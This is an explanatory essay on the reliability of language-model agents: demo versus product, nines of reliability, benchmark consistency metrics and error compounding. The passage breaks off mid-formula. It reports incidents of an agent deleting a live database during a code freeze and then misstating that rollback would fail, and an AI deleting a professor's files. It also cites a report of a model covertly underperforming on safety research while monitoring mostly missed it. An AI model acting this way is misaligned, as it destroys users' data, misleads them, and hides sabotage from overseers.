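# Can language-model systems become dependable everyday software without general intelligence?

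## What separates an impressive demonstration from dependable software?

Software built on language models can solve very hard problems and still fail at simple chores. In November 2026, Anthropic's language model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for about 160 years. The proof is 17.4 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. No person has read it, but six checking programs accept it, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026).

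Earlier that month William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages in an old set of lecture notes and went to lunch. He came back to find that it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He recovered the files from Dropbox and published the story as a warning, which Tom's Hardware repeated in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) points out that nobody has disclosed which Claude model he was using or how it reached his files. The two events may therefore involve quite different systems. Apart from their difficulty, the tasks also differed in that programs checked the whole proof before anyone had to rely on it, while nothing checked the deletion before it happened.

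A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Further training makes it good at following instructions, but on its own it only produces text. An agent is a language model that uses tools to finish a task in several steps. For example, it might search a mailbox, open a booking site, fill in the form and look for the confirmation. The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and limits. The scaffold, not the model, determines whether an agent asked to renumber pages is also able to delete a folder.

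### One success or every success

Someone who demonstrates a system picks the task, prepares the inputs and can retry until the result looks good. A demonstration needs only one success, and a system that completes a task in 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. But even if a system succeeds in 90% of attempts, the chance that ten customers all get what they asked for is only 35%.

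The inputs also differ. Users bring vague requests, half-finished files, odd folder structures and cases the designer never thought of, and they do not know which of these the system handles well. A developer giving a demonstration can avoid inputs the system handles badly, but a product has to cope with them or at least detect them.

Mathematical research is close to the demonstration end of this scale, which partly explains why AI has done so well there. A failed attempt at a proof wastes little besides computing time. Even a published error is usually easy to undo. In October 2026 OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 AI-written mathematics papers within a day over a sign error, according to Novaknown. The developer also controls which system does the work. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about transformations of infinite-dimensional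 space. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof, which passed three separate checkers. Anthropic credits the result to an internal research model, so we can infer little from it about how a public product would perform in ordinary use. The mathematics is real, but even a deep proof is weak evidence that a system can handle refunds dependably.

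### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, described a "demo-to-product gap" in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He said that for some kinds of work the demonstration is easy and the product very hard, especially where failure has serious consequences. He had seen this with cars, where a near-perfect test ride came many years before a usable service. He thinks the gap also exists for serious software, where one mistake in a live system can expose the personal data of millions of people, but mostly not for hobby projects.

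Karpathy measures the gap between a demonstration and dependable software in nines. Each additional nine cuts failures tenfold, so 90% reliability is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, and he says "every single nine is the same amount of work." The table applies this to a service that handles 1,000 tasks a day and to a single user who assigns five.

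| Success rate | Failures at 1,000 tasks a day | Daily failures that this nine removed | A user with five tasks a day meets a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 a day | 900 | every 2 days |
| 99% | 10 a day | 90 | every 20 days |
| 99.9% | 1 a day | 9 | every 200 days |
| 99.99% | 1 every ten days | 0.9 | about every 5½ years |

The third column shows why progress can feel slow even when it is steady. By Karpathy's account, cutting failures from ten a day to one takes a developer as much work as cutting them from a thousand to a hundred, but far fewer people notice the smaller drop. If each nine takes an amount of work *w*, then reducing the failure rate per task to *f* takes *w* × log₁₀(1/*f*). Long tasks are harder still, because each step is another chance to fail.

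The rule comes from one engineer's experience, and he offered it loosely. He was not sure whether his five years at Tesla had covered two nines or three. He also agreed with Patel that software can be changed far faster than anything physical, so the pace at Tesla is a poor guide to how quickly agents will improve.

Taken at face value, though, the rule is rather hopeful. If each nine takes the same amount of work, any level of reliability short of perfection can be reached in a finite number of equal steps. Someone who believes that language models cannot become dependable without some new ability has to go further than Karpathy did and claim that, beyond a certain nine, the work required rises steeply because the remaining failures have a cause that more of the same work doesn't address. The work per nine could also fall, if each new model removes many kinds of failure at once. Much of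 the disagreement about dependable AI is about whether the work per nine stays constant, rises or falls.

Karpathy expected the work on agents to take about a decade, and called the problems "tractable, but they're still difficult." Willison (2025), in a blog post that shares the interview's title, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted that Karpathy used "agent" to mean something like an employee or intern one could hire, which is not the sense Willison prefers. Karpathy said that the agents of 2025, judged by that demanding standard, "just don't work." According to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he has since dated a turning point in coding agents to December 2025, before which they were useful in stretches but needed constant watching. His complaints about the agents of October 2025 are therefore dated, but his argument about nines still applies because it concerns the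 distance between a capability and a product, however new the capability is.

### Assistance and automation

How reliable software must be for a job depends heavily on whether someone checks its output before it takes effect. When software assists, a person reviews the output first, as when a lawyer reads a draft or a programmer reads code, whereas in automation the output takes effect immediately. Karpathy describes an "autonomy slider" with which people gradually hand over more of the work as the tools allow.

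How reliable a system must be before people can stop reviewing its work depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a review costs one dollar of somebody's time and always catches the error. If a failure costs 50 dollars, skipping the review saves money when the system fails on fewer than 2% of tasks. If a failure costs 100,000 dollars, the break-even point is 0.001%, so the system must succeed on more than 99.999% of tasks. The same system can therefore be good enough for the first job and far too unreliable for the second. A system is dependable for a particular job if it succeeds often enough, and fails mildly and predictably enough, for people to leave it unsupervised, meaning that nobody reviews each result before it takes effect.

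In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want. The project was under a freeze, meaning that nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, and he restored the data by hand. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing an automatic separation between test and live databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. These are all changes to the scaffold, and they would have helped just as much if the model had been more or less capable.

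The freeze evidently had not removed the agent's ability to write to the live data. Cross relays a story from September 2026 that shows a similar gap, though nobody has independently verified it. A developer told an agent to change only a copy of some files. A Windows feature that links one folder to another reportedly led the agent out of the copy and into the originals, where it deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A person who is only monitoring the agent has no time to step in at that speed.

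Even a chatbot without tools can automate a task if people act on its advice. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The airline's policy, on a page the reply linked to, excluded claims after travel. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada never explained what sort of chatbot it was running, so the ruling is not evidence about language models in particular. It matters because the tribunal rejected the airline's defence, which was in effect that Moffatt could have checked the answer against another page. The tribunal found no reason why customers should have to double-check one part of a company's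 website against another (*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024). A business that offers automation cannot turn it into assistance afterwards by saying the customer was responsible for checking it.

In autumn 2023, New York City released a chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI service, to explain its rules to business owners, and promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages." When reporters tested it in 2024, it got the minimum wage wrong, and its answers would have led employers to illegally take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords to illegally turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city improved some answers, appeared to narrow the range of questions, and added a notice that users should "always double-check" the information and not treat it as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024). But a shop owner asks the chatbot because she does not know the rule, and to check its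 answer she has to look up the rule herself, which is the work the chatbot was supposed to save. The next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by February 2026 (The Markup, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*, 2026).

These three systems are old by the standards of the field. They illustrate kinds of failure, but finding out how often current products fail requires measurement. Baude's missing syllabus does suggest that the Replit kind of failure continued after 2025.

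### What the question is

Can engineering and steady improvement make systems built on today's language models dependable enough for ordinary unsupervised use, or do the last fractions of a percent of reliability require general intelligence? Ordinary use here means jobs such as issuing refunds, making bookings and keeping files in order. General intelligence is the ability to learn and handle roughly as wide a range of unfamiliar tasks as a competent person can.

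Critics of present systems usually mean one of three more specific abilities rather than all of that at once. It helps to distinguish these abilities because a system might gain one without the others.

- **Handling the unfamiliar.** A customer asks for a refund on a ticket that the airline itself rebooked twice, and no written policy fits. Karpathy found something similar when he wrote an unusual piece of software in 2025: the coding models kept steering him back to the standard way of doing it, although he had deliberately chosen another.
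- **Learning on the job.** A new clerk who hears on Monday that one supplier always sends its invoices twice still knows it on Friday. Karpathy complained that one cannot simply tell a model something and expect it to remember, since it starts each session afresh unless the scaffold supplies notes.
- **Judgment without quick feedback.** Whether it was wise to bend a rule for a loyal customer may take a year to show. Models improve fastest where a program can mark the answer right or wrong within minutes, and much everyday work offers no such mark.

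"General intelligence is necessary" is also at least two claims. The weaker one is that *some* everyday tasks need it, which is true if even one common job can't be done dependably any other way. The stronger one is that *all* of them do, which a single job done dependably without it would refute. Payroll programs and spreadsheets have been dependable for decades without any intelligence, so the stronger claim is only worth discussing for jobs whose inputs are ordinary language or untidy files. Someone could also take a position between the two, accepting that a few awkward refund cases need human-like judgment but expecting software to pass those cases to a human and handle the other 95% alone.

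Neither of the other claims, if true, would settle whether general intelligence is *sufficient* for dependability. Competent people have general intelligence by definition, but they still delete the wrong folder and misquote the refund policy. Employers therefore rely on backups, spending limits and second signatures as well as on hiring good clerks. A machine with the same range of abilities might well need the same precautions.

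## How reliable are today's agents, and does reliability rise with capability?

An average success rate leaves out much of what a business needs to know before it stops reviewing an agent's work. Imagine two agents that face the same ten kinds of refund request. Agent A always gets the same eight right and the other two wrong. Agent B has an 80% chance of getting each kind right. Both succeed 80% of the time, but the owner of agent A can find out which two kinds it gets wrong, send those to a clerk and stop reviewing the rest. Agent B may fail on any request, including a kind it handled correctly the day before.

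### Counting repeated attempts

Running each task several times helps separate capability from reliability. If an agent has a chance *p* of succeeding on a task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and pass^k is the chance that all *k* succeed, *p*ᵏ. For a set of tasks, researchers average each measure across the tasks.

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's probability of solving a given task. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when *p* is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a task it solves half the time scores 0.

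| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Agent B scores higher on pass@5, and for some work it is the better agent. A mathematician with a proof checker can run it five times and keep an attempt that passes. Without a checker, the advantage can disappear. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on how agents fail, describes a test of ten leading agents in which extra attempts did not reliably help, partly because the agents could not tell which attempts had solved the task. On a refund desk, the agent gets one attempt per customer, so pass^5 is the better guide to how five customers with the same request will fare.

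Outcome consistency needs a success rate beside it, because an agent that fails every task every time also scores 1.

### How the Princeton group tested agents

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) reports the broadest measurements so far. Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The researchers think this definition does not fit agents yet, because nobody can list in advance the requests an agent will meet, the websites and databases it uses keep changing, and it can reach the right result in the wrong way, for example by changing the right booking without checking the caller's identity. They therefore identified four recurring demands that industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car making place on safety-critical systems,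 and turned them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metric | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether runs use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | Whether runs cost similar amounts of time and money |
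| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools break, relative to normal accuracy |
| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats or tool names change, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the user rephrases the request, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | How often a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure |
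| | Brier score | Squared gap between confidence and result, which reflects both of the above |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they happen |

Every score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. The group reports safety separately, because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something disastrous in the other 1%.

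Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), GAIA and τ-bench. They used 165 questions from GAIA, each with one correct answer that the agent must find by browsing the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench's airline tasks, the agent handles customer service. It talks to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds in a database, and it succeeds only if the database ends up in the right state. The researchers used 26 of the original 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found mistakes in the other 24.

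Each agent attempted every task five times. The group set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, to zero where the model allowed it. The runs still differed because the provider's servers round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing. The group tested sensitivity to wording by having GPT-4o rewrite each request five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. They also made tool calls fail at random 20% of the time and changed the format of dates, field names and tool responses. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then read the record of the run and judged whether the agent had broken a rule, for example by refunding the wrong amount.

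An earlier preprint of the study miscalculated outcome consistency. Its formula gave zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed, so four successes out of five scored the same as two. The corrected formula gives 0.36 for four out of five and 0.04 for two out of five. The group explains the correction on its results website, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The preprint's consistency figures are therefore too low, and the figures below are the corrected ones.

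### What improved and what did not

Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability rose only a little. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Models from the three companies scored similarly, which suggests that the slow improvement has a common cause. In late November 2026, the tracker still covered the same 15 models. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all released in April or May, so the results don't directly cover models released in the second half of the year.

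The overall score hides large differences between the metrics. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Provider* page for Google, readers can compare two models from the same product line that were released 13 months apart.

| Score | GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash | τ-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46.7% | 79.2% | 59.0% | 80.8% |
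| Outcome consistency | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Order of actions | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Calibration | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Compliance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Most recent models score close to 1 on robustness to broken tools and changed formats. The fault test makes 20% of calls fail, but in the group's published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. An error therefore reaches the agent on only about 2% of calls. The near-perfect scores show that agents can cope with an occasional glitch, but not how they would cope with an hour-long outage or a redesigned database.

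Rewording a request lowers agents' accuracy more than a server error does. On GAIA, the robustness scores for rephrasing range from 0.66 to 1.00 across the 15 agents. Agents lose less accuracy on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because an airline desk offers only a few valid actions, so an agent that slightly misreads a request often still takes the same action. In an open web search, a slight misreading can change what the agent does from the first step. Newer models are generally somewhat less sensitive to wording.

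The group also reports clear progress on calibration, but some of it results from higher accuracy. An agent that says it is 100% certain every time gets a calibration score equal to its accuracy. On τ-bench, both Gemini Flash models have calibration scores within about one point of their accuracy (0.60 against 59.0%, and 0.81 against 80.8%). The newer model is right more often, but these scores don't show that it has become better at judging when it is right. The progress is more convincing on GAIA, where the best-calibrated agent scores 0.97 with an accuracy of only 68.5%, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues single out the Claude models as well calibrated, although they found Claude Opus 4.7 consistently underconfident on GAIA.

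Discrimination, which measures how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, matters more to anyone who wants the agent to handle the easy cases and pass on the rest. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Between the two Gemini Flash models, the score on GAIA fell from 0.77 to 0.57. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was almost useless for this purpose, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 could identify their likely failures, modestly well. An agent's average confidence can thus match a failure rate of about one in five without indicating which tasks failed. The decline may have occurred because a better model no longer makes the mistakes that were easy to recognise, and its remaining failures look like successes. The study does not test that explanation.

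Safety improved too. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke a rule on 14% of τ-bench tasks, and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 3%. Violations by recent models were mostly minor. But the most common kind across all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and handling charges and refunds is a job that a business would want to automate.

Progress on outcome consistency varies by model. Gemini's scores rose more than the study's summary suggests, while those of OpenAI's models changed less. On τ-bench, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 60.3% and an overall consistency score of 0.80, according to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. The leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 79.5% and 0.84, so accuracy rose by 19 points while consistency hardly changed.

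On GAIA, GPT-5.5 solved 62.8% of its attempts, with an outcome consistency of only 0.60. Even that score is probably too high, because a few attempts can agree by luck. If an agent's true consistency is *C*, its score from five runs will average *C* + (1 − *C*)/5, so a score of 0.60 corresponds to a true consistency of about 0.50. If *p* is the chance of solving a given task, true consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the chance of solving it twice in a row is *p*², which equals *p* minus a quarter of 1 − (2*p* − 1)². Averaged over GAIA tasks, GPT-5.5's chance of solving the same task twice in a row is therefore about 0.628 − 0.125, or 50%, while its chance of succeeding at least once in two tries is about 75%. A user who sees the agent complete a task once and relies on it for the same task the next day is taking a real risk.

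### Why larger models were often less consistent

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings* page attributes this to larger models having more ways of solving a problem. A small model may find a fact the same way every time, while a large one may search the web in one run, write a program in the next and open an attached file in the third. These methods do not all succeed equally often.

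The scores for individual actions fit this explanation. Agents tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but take them in a different order. On GAIA, Gemini 3.5 Flash scores 0.82 for repeating the same mix of actions and 0.61 for repeating their order. A different order does no harm if the refund is still correct, although it makes the agent harder to audit. Variety is an advantage for some work, such as brainstorming slogans. Rabanser and colleagues advise users to leave out metrics that don't suit their purpose.

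Another, simpler reason is the way the formula scores consistency. A weak model that fails a task every time gets a perfect score of 1. If a stronger model solves the task half the time, its score is 0, and the score rises again only as the success rate climbs from 50% towards 100%. The least accurate of the 15 agents on GAIA succeeded in 12.9% of its attempts and had an outcome consistency of 0.84, the same as three agents that succeeded in between 68% and 80%. Some of the inconsistency of larger models could therefore be temporary, occurring while they have only partly learned a task.

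That can't be the full explanation, because agents with similar accuracy score so differently. GPT-5.5 scored 0.60 at an accuracy of 62.8%, while another agent scored 0.84 at 68.5%. The group also sorted the GAIA tasks by difficulty. For most models, consistency either rose or fell steadily as the tasks got harder, whereas the formula alone would lead one to expect the most variable results on tasks of medium difficulty.

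Models that write out their reasoning before answering were more reliable on average than those that do not. But their reliability improved more slowly than their accuracy, and on τ-bench they were not significantly more consistent.

### How much weight the results can bear

Two benchmarks cover a small part of what people ask agents to do, and 26 airline tasks are very few. If those tasks are a sample of what an airline's customers might ask, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of up to 8 percentage points, so the small rise in consistency from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on τ-bench could easily be noise. The long-run trend across 15 models is better supported than any comparison between two of them.

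The group used one scaffold for each benchmark, so the scores describe a model together with that scaffold. A commercial product with better tools and stricter limits might be much more reliable. The group plans to test products that people use for programming, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. However, Albayaydh and colleagues conclude from the papers they reviewed that adding scaffolding does not always improve reliability. In one category of test, a mode designed to make models call tools in a clean format produced about 77.5 incorrect function calls on average, compared with 21 under ordinary prompting.

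Holistic Agent Leaderboard describes repairs to the GAIA scaffold after faults were discovered before the final version. Agents could find the answers through a file stored next to the task, a folder name that gave away the benchmark, or websites that host copies of it. A missing software component also made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. Such a failure makes the model look unreliable even though the model didn't cause it, and the same can happen in any product.

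The safety scores depend on GPT-4o's judgment, which can also be wrong. Where the group set the temperature to zero, agents may have looked more reliable than they would be in products that use a higher temperature to get better answers.

The choice of metrics also affects the conclusion. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score, and many of the older models already scored near the top on it, leaving little room for improvement. But progress really has been slow on two measures that matter a great deal for an unsupervised agent: whether it succeeds again on a task it has solved before, and whether it can tell its failures from its successes.

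Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their tests could have given warning of incidents such as the Replit deletion and the bad advice from New York City's chatbot. They base this on matching each incident to a metric afterwards, and did not run the tests on those systems. A test for severe errors could plausibly have exposed an agent willing to delete a database, but only if the test had given the agent access to a database it could delete.

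### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

One might object that reliability does not deserve separate attention, and that developers should keep making models more capable because reliability will follow. A model that solves every task is perfectly consistent, and if it is always fully confident, it is also perfectly calibrated.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a model that never fails, but say the point has little practical use because current models are far from perfect accuracy. Two agents with the same imperfect accuracy can still differ in the way agents A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues also say that perfect accuracy will stay out of reach for the foreseeable future, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

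The formula for consistency shows that the objection is partly right. If an agent's average success rate is *a*, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2*a* − 1)², the value it takes when every task has the same chance of success. At 80% accuracy that minimum is 0.36, so equally accurate agents can still differ widely in consistency. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so greater capability eventually forces consistency up, well before accuracy is perfect. It does not guarantee better discrimination, because an agent that is right 99% of the time may still be unable to tell which 1% of cases it is getting wrong.

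The argument about harder benchmarks is weaker, because a new benchmark does not make an existing job, such as handling bereavement refunds, any harder. A model could learn to handle one airline's refunds reliably while still failing the hardest tests. People do tend to give better systems harder work, so the average user may keep seeing failures. But someone deciding whether to leave a particular job to an agent can expect that job's difficulty to stay roughly the same.

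In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that separate measures of reliability stop mattering at three to five nines (99.9% to 99.999%) for unsupervised, high-stakes work. They do not think language-model agents are on course to reach that level, but they explain how they could be wrong. Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, but not necessarily slowly, and a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that extrapolation because, like Karpathy, they expect each further nine to be about as hard as the last.

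The study's data cannot settle this objection. Its best agents succeed about 80% of the time, which is short of the first nine (90%), so the data cannot show whether the third nine (99.9%) will be harder to reach than the second (99%). Across the range from about 13% to 80% accuracy, the other qualities did not improve as quickly as accuracy, but the objection could still turn out to be right at 99.9%.

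### Would general intelligence be enough?

No existing system can cleanly test whether general intelligence would be enough to make software dependable, but human performance provides a partial test. GAIA uses questions chosen to be simple for humans and hard for machines, and people still typically get nearly 10% of them wrong. That error rate would be a problem for any business that processes a thousand orders a day. People would presumably do better on a routine job they had practised for years, but the improvement would come from practice and procedure.

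In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied how errors change as models grow. They ran the same task many times and divided the models' errors into bias and variance. Bias is the systematic part, the error that remains after averaging over all the runs. Variance is the random part, the scatter from one run to the next. They call variance's share of the total error *incoherence*. With squared error, agent A has an incoherence of zero, because it fails the same two tasks in the same way every time. For agent B, bias contributes 0.2², or 0.04, on each task and variance contributes 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, so its incoherence is 80%.

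They measured this on science questions, programming tasks and other tests, and found that the longer a model reasoned or acted, the more random its failures became. Larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on the hardest tasks they were no more coherent, and sometimes less. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models of various sizes to imitate a mathematical procedure step by step. As size increased, the models improved faster at aiming for the right result than at reaching it consistently.

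Incoherence is the share of a model's errors that are random, so a larger model can make fewer random errors and still be more incoherent if its systematic errors have fallen even faster. The finding is therefore compatible with larger models being better in every respect. But it undermines the idea that greater ability by itself makes a system consistent, especially on the long tasks for which people most want agents. Systems with general intelligence might be an exception, but anyone who claims this has to explain why the trend would reverse.

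A model's capability is also a poor guide to whether the model will use it. OpenAI reported in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some AI safety research without saying so. On matched programming tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as research to make models more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model, showed essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. The company's monitoring mostly missed the behaviour, and its researchers have not found the exact cause.

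This result concerns one model and an unusual kind of work, and a request to move a flight is unlikely to raise ethical doubts. The comparison also does not show that greater capability caused the gap, since the two models may differ in many other ways and the gap grew during a particular stage of training. But a person who relies on an agent needs it either to do the job as well as it can or to say that it will not. GPT-6 Astra could have done better work than it delivered, so greater intelligence alone would not have solved the problem.

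## How do small error rates add up over a long task?

To move a passenger to another flight, an agent has to find the booking, read the fare rules, search for seats, work out the price difference, charge it and confirm the change. If each of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, and one failed step ruins the task, the agent completes the task with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes 82% of 20-step tasks, 37% of 100-step tasks and almost no 1,000-step tasks.

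In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this arithmetic to argue against autoregressive language models, which produce text one word or word fragment at a time, each depending on the text so far. If every fragment has a small chance of taking the answer off course, the chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun thought this flaw was inherent in the design, so bigger models of the same kind would not fix it.

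The argument assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step, and that the model never recovers from one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) sets out these assumptions before testing how models behave.

Errors ruin fewer tasks when they cluster than when they are independent. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes about 37% of its 100-step tasks if its errors are independent, but 99% if they all come from the one task in a hundred that confuses it from start to finish.

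Recovery matters even more. If an agent with a 99% success rate per step notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective success rate rises to 99.9%, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. If each line of a ten-million-line mathematical proof has a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error that stays in the text, the chance of a flawless proof is only about 1 in 22,000. But a proof checker rejects a faulty line, and its author can try again. A booking agent also gets some error messages it can act on, and a scaffold can add chances to recover, such as by having several copies of a model vote on each step. An agent can't undo a refund sent to the wrong account or the deletion of a folder without a backup. LeCun's argument is strongest for work with steps like these, though they are often a small part of the work.

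### Small gains per step, large gains in length

Sinha and colleagues keep both assumptions for now and solve the formula for task length. If a user wants a success rate of *s* for the whole task, the task can have at most *H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps.

| Success rate per step | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
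| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length of task an agent can manage. If its accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the agent can handle tasks twice as long after each rise, even though the shrinking gains look like progress running out. A rise from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long possible. LeCun used this arithmetic as an objection, but it is also a reason to keep improving models whose single-step scores already look nearly perfect.

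The right-hand column is less encouraging because a user who wants 99% success instead of 50% has to accept tasks about 70 times shorter, and most everyday chores take more than one step.

### What happens when models see their own mistakes

To test whether the error rate stays constant, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they sent one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so a failure could only come from carrying out the instructions badly.

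The test covered two families of models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which were told to give the total at once without reasoning first. All but the two smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by the 15th turn. With a steady accuracy of 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns for half the runs to contain a mistake. Reaching that point at 15 turns corresponds to an accuracy of only about 95.5% per step. Among models that began with nearly perfect scores, the larger ones lasted much longer than the smaller ones, and most of that difference would not have shown up in a test of single steps.

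Accuracy also fell as the conversation went on. This could have been because the conversation was getting longer, which is known to make language models perform worse, or because it was filling up with the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. With a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start. It fell further with every increase in the share of wrong answers. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*, and making the models larger did not reduce it. They suspect that it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

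Self-conditioning begins only after the first mistake, so it would make no difference under LeCun's assumptions, by which that mistake has already failed the task. In practice, an agent can often fix a mistake, and self-conditioning matters because it makes the agent worse when it needs to recover.

The effect disappeared in models that reason in writing before they answer. Reasoning also greatly increased how many additions a model could do in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3, answering immediately, failed at four, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. GPT-5 led the 2025 comparison with more than 2,100, followed by Claude 4 Sonnet with 432. Those scores are out of date, but the result still counts against the view that growing error rates are unavoidable in models that write one fragment at a time, because the reasoning models also write that way.

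Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more random the longer a model reasoned. In a running sum, every step is also equally hard and the model never has to decide what to do next, whereas most jobs mix trivial steps with a few difficult ones.

### How METR measures the length of a task

Counting steps works poorly for real jobs, because "fix this bug" can be one step or fifty depending on who counts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models' abilities, instead measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It does not measure how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

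METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task under time, and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. These people are new to the project, so a "two-hour task" is two hours for a capable new hire and probably less for someone who knows the code. An agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time *t*:

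chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

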